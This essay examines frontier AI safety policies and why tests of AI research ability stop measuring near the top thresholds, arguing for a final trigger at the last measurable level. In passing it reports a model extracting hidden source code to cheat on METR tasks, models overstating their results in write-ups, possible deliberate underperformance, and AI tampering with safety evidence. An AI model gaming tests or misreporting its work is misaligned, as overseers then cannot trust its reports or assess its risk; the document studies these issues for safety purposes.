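# Using the last measurable AI research threshold to trigger the strongest safeguards

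## Capability thresholds and where they stop

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's written plan for handling the dangers of its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily and can change them, though California and the European Union have since introduced legal requirements that partly overlap with them.

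Each developer's policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards reduce the risk from a model. They include security against theft, monitoring, checks on the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended), limits on use, and a pause in development. Some thresholds concern help with biological or chemical weapons. The highest thresholds concern AI research automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of human AI researchers and engineers.

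Tests of AI research ability become unreliable near the top of the scale. A developer could define a higher level, but nobody would know when a model had reached it. One response is to stop adding levels and commit to the strongest safeguards at the last level that tests can detect. Another is to switch at that point from testing models to limiting the computing power that goes into them.

### From test result to safeguard

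Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pairs each threshold with the safeguards required once a model reaches it. For example, a model reaches the lower of the two weapons thresholds when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then protect that model against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers.

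Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on every model. It required a new round when a model showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last model tested, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

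To keep a model under the weaker safeguards, Anthropic had to rule out the threshold by showing evidence that the model lacked the capability. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic considered both of its AI research thresholds ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This easier test is a sound substitute for a harder one, but it can rule out the thresholds only while models fail it.

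OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the same plan with two levels, High and Critical. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical means that a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at High, and also during development for a model at Critical, whether or not it plans a release. One of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which kinds of capability to track is that the capability be measurable.

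In 2026 OpenAI had to use the upper level for the first time, in cybersecurity. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated September 3.

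The mechanism can work. When tests could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, it was treated as crossed for practical purposes, and some work stopped. But only about a month passed between that finding and the finished system card. A Critical rating stops work only until the company itself decides which safeguards are enough.

### Why AI research sits at the top

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July 8, treats automated AI research as a threat mainly because it alone could speed up capability gains so much that every other threat on the company's list develops very quickly. When Anthropic first added an AI research threshold, in October 2024, it worried that such advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. OpenAI similarly warns that its current practices could become too weak to spot new dangers, including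 dangers to human control of the system itself.

Anthropic raises a further difficulty in its recommendations to the industry. By the time a model can automate research, AI systems may be producing much of the analysis the company uses to judge risk, and they may also be good at deception. Some of the evidence about whether the model is safe would then come from the model itself. Anthropic therefore recommends a very high standard of evidence, with careful attention to the chance that AI systems have tampered with it.

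Anthropic's current threshold covers automated research in any field where fast progress could disrupt international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess than the others. If tests can no longer measure AI research capability, there is little reason to expect better tests for robotics.

### The top thresholds as written

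All three developers describe the top of the scale as the point where AI can replace the researchers or has made progress much faster. Google DeepMind treats these as separate levels, called "automation" and "acceleration", in the September 2025 version of its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a single threshold that can be met in either way.

| Developer and date of text | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress | Level above |
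|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI capabilities advance at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | One generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | None |
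| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | None |

Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double speed contains two years of that growth, which multiplies effective compute by about 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. Anthropic adds that doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace.

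OpenAI's threshold is far higher on this scale. A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time means five years' progress in one, if the pace holds for a full year. On Anthropic's example baseline, that would be a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. The two companies start from different baselines, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a developer could pass Anthropic's speed threshold and still be far below OpenAI's.

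OpenAI defines its threshold by two alternatives. It labels the superhuman research agent a leading indicator, which appears before the change it warns of, and the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, which appears only after the change has happened. A company that waits to see the speed-up sustained for several months will already have spent those months in the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, but the trigger then depends on a forecast.

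To apply its test of speed, Anthropic must also compare current progress both with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must then find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. These questions concern the company and the industry, so examining a single model could not answer them, and people of good faith could disagree about the answers for the same year.

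The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rising pace, but it "has proven difficult to operationalize", according to the change log. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since revised the definition twice, in April and July. The July revision excludes cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level or slows because something else is holding it back. Anthropic decided not to count these as crossings because the trend might simply continue. The exclusion has some logic, but it means a model could do an enormous share of the work without meeting the speed test if chips or some other input ran short at the same time.

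### Where OpenAI's models stand

Axios also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. No new version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's most recent safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), still uses the April 2025 framework's categories and its High and Critical levels, so that framework's wording remains the best guide to what the company has promised.

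Under that wording, a model rates High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra reaches that level, but the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and all of the GPT-5.6 models fall short. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that Astra is the first model at that level to be released externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but does not expect the added monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when it matters most.

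Both models also rate Critical in cybersecurity. In self-improvement, then, Astra stands one level below the top, and above the top there is nothing.

The contents list of the November card includes a section on the evaluations OpenAI used to assess Critical capability in biology, and another on those that informed its Critical assessment in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it lists evaluations for High and some "additional informational assessments", but no section on tests for Critical. The additional assessments may bear on whether a model is Critical, but OpenAI does not present a named set of tests for this in the one category where a Critical model could hasten all the other dangers.

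### How Anthropic gave up on the next level

Anthropic's early policy sorted the company's protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. The company promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below, so that there would always be a next level in writing.

Anthropic withdrew that promise in March 2025 because, according to its change log, the promise would add needless complexity and thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be strong in biology and weak in research, so there may be no single next level that covers all its abilities. Anthropic instead committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to stronger safeguards.

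The same revision divided the AI research threshold in two. Under Anthropic's May 2025 wording, a model reached the lower level when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the upper level when it could cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. The upper level required at least security against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that stronger security might be needed.

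The February 2026 rewrite went further by no longer listing specific controls for models Anthropic has yet to build, though Anthropic still uses safety levels to describe its current protections. Such lists had proved "overly rigid", and Anthropic prefers to state what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It also concedes that it cannot say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

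Anthropic once required a sixfold safety buffer in its testing, but dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be. A precise rule based on a guess has little value. But an outsider can check whether a company has implemented a list of controls much more easily than whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

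What the thresholds commit Anthropic to also changed in February. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Now it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

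The 2026 text keeps only the highest AI research threshold and drops the one for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic briefly acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding versions of the safeguards.

### Three ways to go on

A developer in this position can still define higher tiers. OpenAI moved in this direction on November 30, 2026, with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The post calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going past it. According to ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants to locate the thresholds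 partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would pass the check. In a short commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh for a first proposal, but the thresholds do not constrain anyone until their positions are set. Leaving them unset is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rule that it tracks only capabilities it can measure.

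Under a final trigger, the developer defines no capability tier above the last measurable threshold, which is the highest level at which tests can still show, with an acceptable error rate, whether a model has reached it. The developer commits to apply the strongest safeguards once a model crosses that threshold. No developer's policy does quite this. OpenAI comes nearest when it explains that its framework has a High level for self-improvement because the safety and security work required at Critical is so large that much of it must be under way by the time a model reaches High. But at High in this category, the framework requires security controls of the High standard, and it requires a halt only at Critical. Anthropic briefly mentions easier-to-measure thresholds, but it also pairs them with weaker safeguards rather than the strongest.

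The remaining option is a compute proxy, which sets a limit or trigger on computing power instead of measured capability. Anthropic's fourfold rule was a weaker version, in which a rise in effective compute required the company to retest a model but did not by itself trigger any safeguards. Under a full compute proxy, the amount of computing would determine when the safeguards apply or when training must stop. Developers can count arithmetic operations long after their tests of research ability have stopped being useful, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year as algorithms improve.

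## Why tests of AI research ability run out

The best-known measure of how well AI systems do research and engineering work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

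### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The professionals have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and probably take less time for someone who already works on the code. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

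The model then attempts each task six times inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Reviewers check the runs for cheating. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

METR finally fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and h and b are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 0.7, for example, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long as h.

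To find h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Without the failures, the results don't show where the curve falls, so an enormous value of h fits them about as well as a moderately large one.

### Too few hard tasks

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that all measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable, and Mythos Preview was the first model to score in that range. METR's measurements of two earlier Anthropic models already had large uncertainty.

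| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals extend much further above the estimates than below them. For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is a little under half the estimate, while the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. Mythos Preview has a longer horizon but a lower upper limit, an indication of how little evidence supports the upper limits. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. She does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

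Five tasks can give only a rough estimate of a model's ability, even if they are independent samples of long research work. A model that would succeed at half of all such work passes all five only about 3% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the model does better than that. But a perfect score does little to distinguish a model that would succeed at 80% of the work, which passes all five a third of the time, from one that would succeed at 99%, which does so 95% of the time. A model that fails all five could still have a success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With fifty tasks and no successes, that upper limit drops to about 6%.

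A test is saturated once models score so high that it no longer shows how capable they are. This can happen well short of a perfect score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, treats SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, as effectively saturated because Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Every test contains some errors. In ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous, so when scores are already high, a better score may reflect only agreement with the mistakes.

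When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new version still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). Developers also train their models on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, so success on one or two more would considerably lengthen a model's measured time horizon.

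Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have completed without cheating.

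### The cost of timing people

The human times also contain errors. In its standard analysis, METR treats each time as exact and leaves out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without these simplifications. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon estimated for a single model, but a threshold depends on the single-model estimate.

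The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizon estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the results. METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternative curves lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones.

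More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but people have to do them first. Having two people do each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work (2 × 50 × 32), which could easily cost more than a million dollars. If each task took a working month, or about 160 hours, the same plan would take 16,000 hours. Some of the people would fail, and their attempts would add nothing to the average. A frontier developer could afford either set of tasks, but a nonprofit would find it harder.

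However, more money cannot shorten the wait, because a task that takes one person a year takes at least a year to time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow roughly tenfold before the first person finished. Testers can ask experts to estimate the time instead, but the test then depends on a guess about how long the task takes.

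### Having an ability, lacking it and going far beyond it

Developers use tests to support claims that a model has an ability, lacks it, or is far beyond it.

Testers need successes to show that a model has an ability. A success without cheating on a hard task proves that the model can do that task, and many successes on varied tasks support a broader claim. This evidence remains valid after a test is saturated. A model that passes every eight-hour software task in a good suite can do eight-hour software tasks of that kind, even if the suite is no longer useful for ranking it against other models.

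The claim still covers only that kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier and often has no result that a program can score. The comparison is partly unfair to METR, which warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, but it is evidence against treating a week-long horizon as equivalent to a week of a researcher's job.

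Testers can rule out an ability only by seeing the model fail, but a model can fail for many reasons. It may lack the ability or be underperforming on purpose, or the testers may have used a poor scaffold or stopped the run too early. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the practical progress of 2025 to Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models, and complains that METR does not test with them. METR does list both among the scaffolds it may choose. Still, a failure cannot rule out much if the test setup was weaker than the one the developer's own staff use.

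Once a model saturates a test, it no longer fails the tasks. A model that passes Anthropic's test with two-to-eight-hour tasks might be able to replace a research team or might be nowhere near it. The developer therefore can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, even though it may still be well short, and this happens long before a test could establish that it has crossed. Similarly, the interval for Mythos Preview supports the claim that the model's horizon is longer than eight hours, but it cannot rule out 40 hours, a full working week.

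Testers cannot use human performance to check a claim that a model is far beyond expert level. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and nobody can time people on a task that no person can complete. Testers can give models unsolved research problems, and a correct solution shows that the model did something people had not managed. But each problem works only once, because its solution may then enter the training data of later models. The number of problems solved also doesn't show whether a model is slightly or vastly better than the best researchers, and OpenAI's Critical threshold of a superhuman research scientist requires drawing a line somewhere in that range.

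Testers can still compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison didn't require measuring what an unaided expert could do. However, it gives only the difference between two models on one task, which doesn't provide a fixed point that a policy could use as a threshold.

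### When staff opinion takes over

Anthropic ran out of usable tests in February 2026. Its tests had ruled out that earlier models had reached its lower AI research threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored at the top of the scale. Anthropic then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. They said no, so Anthropic treated the model as below the threshold.

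The 16 researchers were well placed to judge, and they were probably right, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on tidy tasks and a junior researcher's job involves more than such tasks. But a survey like this has no known error rate. The researchers used the same tools at the same company, so they could easily share a mistake, and surveying more of their colleagues would not correct it. They also worked for the company that needed the answer, and nobody outside it could repeat the survey.

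The tests themselves have since come to rely partly on judgement too. METR released a new suite on November 20, 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that have no single checkable answer. On checkable tasks, time horizons continued to grow exponentially. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

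In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its staff score the designs. The staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to a senior researcher's work, and models still fail at them, so they can provide evidence that models lack an ability. But a year of progress shows up as a change from one phrase to another, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

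### Tests that still leave room at the top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test that avoids the cost of timing people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already seen the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

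Epoch did not need to pay anyone for a baseline because researchers had already done the work, and the scores left plenty of room for improvement. This is good evidence that some measurement is still possible. But the test covered only one problem, and it lost much of its value once newer models had learned about the answer. To keep running tests like this, Epoch needs new human discoveries that are not yet in any model's training data, and there will be fewer of these if AI systems come to make most discoveries.

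Two further findings agree with Epoch's. Agents that worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In November, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Together, these findings make it unlikely that the tested models could fully replace a company's researchers.

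Tests of AI research ability provide much less evidence about acceleration, the other way to cross the top thresholds. A model can fail all these tests and still speed up research enormously if people supply the judgement it lacks. METR (2026) asked about acceleration directly when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, but its own testing consisted of five tasks over ten business days. METR said it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

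### Could the pace of progress replace the tests?

If models can do research, AI progress should speed up, so a developer can look for the speed-up instead of setting more tasks. METR relied largely on this approach when it found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Its advantage over a test suite is that it covers all of research, including the messy parts that no program can score.

A company needs some measure of capability before it can say how fast capability is growing. Anthropic used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Measuring the pace of progress therefore depends on the same kind of tests that it is supposed to replace. If those tests saturate, the index becomes less informative unless someone keeps adding harder ones.

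The speed-up is also "intrinsically a lagging metric" (METR, 2026), and a developer must still separate AI's share of it from other causes. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) follows the chain of assumptions from overall progress back to researchers' productivity. In the example in Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year. If computing power keeps its usual pace, overall progress can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast, by a factor of 27 instead of 3. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

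AI research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

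The agreement is fragile. If labour had a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.5, a threefold speed-up would need less than five times as much labour, instead of nine times as much. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the staff reports are another survey of opinion.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts most of a company's internal research and engineering as automated when giving up AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers. This definition is clear and needs no test suite, but no company will run the experiment. The paper therefore suggests tracking how much code agents write, the length of the tasks they can do, and how helpful technical staff find them. Direct trials of productivity are also difficult because many developers now run several agents at once, which, as METR (2026)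 notes, complicates any measure based on the time for each task.

Outsiders may also be unable to see the best evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Real-world output can add to the case that research has accelerated, but it is a poor way to rule out that the acceleration is about to begin, and a safety policy depends on settling that question before the models are in use.

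### What "last measurable" can mean

A threshold is measurable only if tests can show either that a model has reached it or that it has not. The acceptable error rate has to cover both clearing a model that has crossed the threshold and flagging one that has not, because a test that flags every model never misses a dangerous one but is useless. Tests lose the power to rule out an ability before they lose the power to confirm it, so the last measurable threshold is the highest level that testers can still rule out for most models below it, while rarely clearing a model above it.

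Requiring 95% confidence makes the last measurable threshold lower than one might expect. METR considered its measurements reliable up to 16 hours. It estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at under five hours, but the upper limit was over 20, so at 95% confidence its tests could not have ruled out a 16-hour threshold. METR did not believe the model was that capable, and a developer that accepted more risk of wrongly clearing a model could have trusted that judgement and ruled the threshold out. The last measurable threshold therefore depends on the error rate the developer chooses.

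Better tests raise the highest level of ability that can be measured, as METR's November suite did for checkable tasks, but they may not keep it above the models for long. If a suite has good coverage up to four times the best model's time horizon, models will reach that limit after two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. The measurable level can also fall when testers have too little time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers describe getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release, while METR needs at least one to two weeks to produce a time horizon. Cheating and leaked answers lower the level further. It also differs between kinds of work, because a suite that covers week-long coding tasks may have nothing comparable for choosing a research direction. A developer that commits to act at the last measurable threshold therefore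 has to name the ability, the test, the error rate and the date on which it fixed them.

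## The argument for a final trigger and how to place it

The case for a final trigger, reconstructed here from pieces in different places, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer cannot act on a tier if it cannot tell when a model has reached it.
2. Once a model has passed the last measurable threshold, there is no evidence that it is not far more capable.
3. The strongest safeguards take a long time to build.
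4. So a developer should treat a model that crosses the last measurable threshold as if it had reached the highest level.

The conclusion is about how to act, so accepting it doesn't require believing that a model just past the line could replace a research department. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and reasoning, makes a closely related argument. It calls on OpenAI to replace a vague top threshold with a promise to halt at one concrete level.

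### Weak points in the premises

A developer can act on a tier without detecting it, as OpenAI did with Astra when it held back training because it could not rule out the Critical level. But once every new model saturates the tests, a developer that follows this practice can't rule out the upper tier for any of them. In effect, the tier then starts at the level where the tests stop measuring, which gives the developer a final trigger it never planned. If it names that level in advance, it has more time to prepare and less room to argue afterwards about when the trigger was reached.

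The claim that no evidence remains is too strong. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. The newsletter Understanding AI had already described the same difficulty with Opus 4.6. But METR still had other evidence. Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. Its results also looked roughly in line with the trend. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

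Much of this remaining evidence comes from the developer. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In its observations on Mythos 5.2 later that month, METR (2026) considered full automation of AI research unlikely but said it was uncertain.

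The trend is least helpful when a model jumps ahead of it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. METR's estimate for an early version was at least 16 hours. Three tasks prove little, but they are a reason not to assume that a model past the measurable range is only just past it. It is more defensible to assume that tests alone can no longer rule out a much higher level, and that the other evidence depends on information from the developer or on progress having stayed on trend.

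The strongest safeguards take a long time to build, as OpenAI accepts. That is a reason to start building them early, not to apply them all as soon as a model crosses the threshold. If the work takes a year and begins only at the crossing, the developer must either stop for a year or run increasingly capable models without the safeguards. A final trigger therefore needs either an earlier warning level that starts the work or a promise to halt until the safeguards are ready.

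The conclusion also requires a premise about costs. Suppose the strongest safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm H if the model is dangerous, which has probability p. The safeguards are worth having when p is greater than C/H. If the harm is 50 times the cost, for example, any chance above 2% is enough. METR's word "unlikely" is compatible with a chance well above 2%, so two people could accept its assessment of Mythos 5.2 and still disagree about whether to apply the safeguards.

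### Models only slightly past the line

A critic can fairly object that the rule treats a model with a 17-hour horizon the same as one that could replace every researcher at the company. If developers test often, the model that sets off the trigger will probably be only slightly past it, and the developer will have to apply the strongest safeguards before they are needed.

The two cases are hard to tell apart. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so a model that seems to be right at a 16-hour threshold may be more than three times past it. The safeguards also protect later models, which will be further past the threshold, so some of the early spending is money the developer would have to spend later anyway.

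If a new test suite can rule out a higher level of capability with the same error rate as the old one, the last measurable threshold rises and the developer can move the trigger up. Models only slightly past the old threshold would then not need the strongest safeguards, but the developer would also have a motive to commission tests that give the result it wants. The developer should therefore have to fix the new test and its pass mark before anyone runs the model on it.

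### How testing falls behind capability

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this problem. The model places dangers on a single scale of severity and gives each level a detection rate, r, for how readily tests reveal that an AI system can reach it. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. Tests above the system's true level always fail, so the estimate can never be too high.

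Let L be the threshold and T the system's true level, somewhere above L. The chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from L to T

If the detection rate is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(T − L)). Only tests between the threshold and the true level matter, because passing a test below the threshold cannot show that a system has crossed it.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per period reproduce their results. When the tests detect the crossing, the better set takes 0.5 periods on average and the weaker set takes 1.5. The weaker set misses the crossing about 8% of the time.

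They then lower the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, to model a case where nobody could build harder tests. The formula gives the following chances that the crossing is still undetected when the true level reaches 10.

| Position of threshold | Better tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 5 | 9% | 41% |
| 6, where testing drops off | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 82% | 82% |

The last row matches the paper's finding that a threshold beyond the drop-off goes undetected more than 80% of the time, which supports the premise that a developer cannot act on a tier it cannot detect. But the final trigger can fail too. In the row above, a threshold at the very edge of the measurable range fails two times in three, because almost no tests remain above it to show that it has been crossed. METR's older suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so a trigger at 16 hours would sit close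 to that edge.

The paper also considers how to divide a limited testing budget. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget in every period between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe levels. Testers who spend everything near the frontier have to guess how fast danger is rising, and their errors accumulate. If they test only for a distant threshold, they can't see systems approaching it and may cut back because nothing seems to be happening. Starting late costs more, since testers must build the same suite in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

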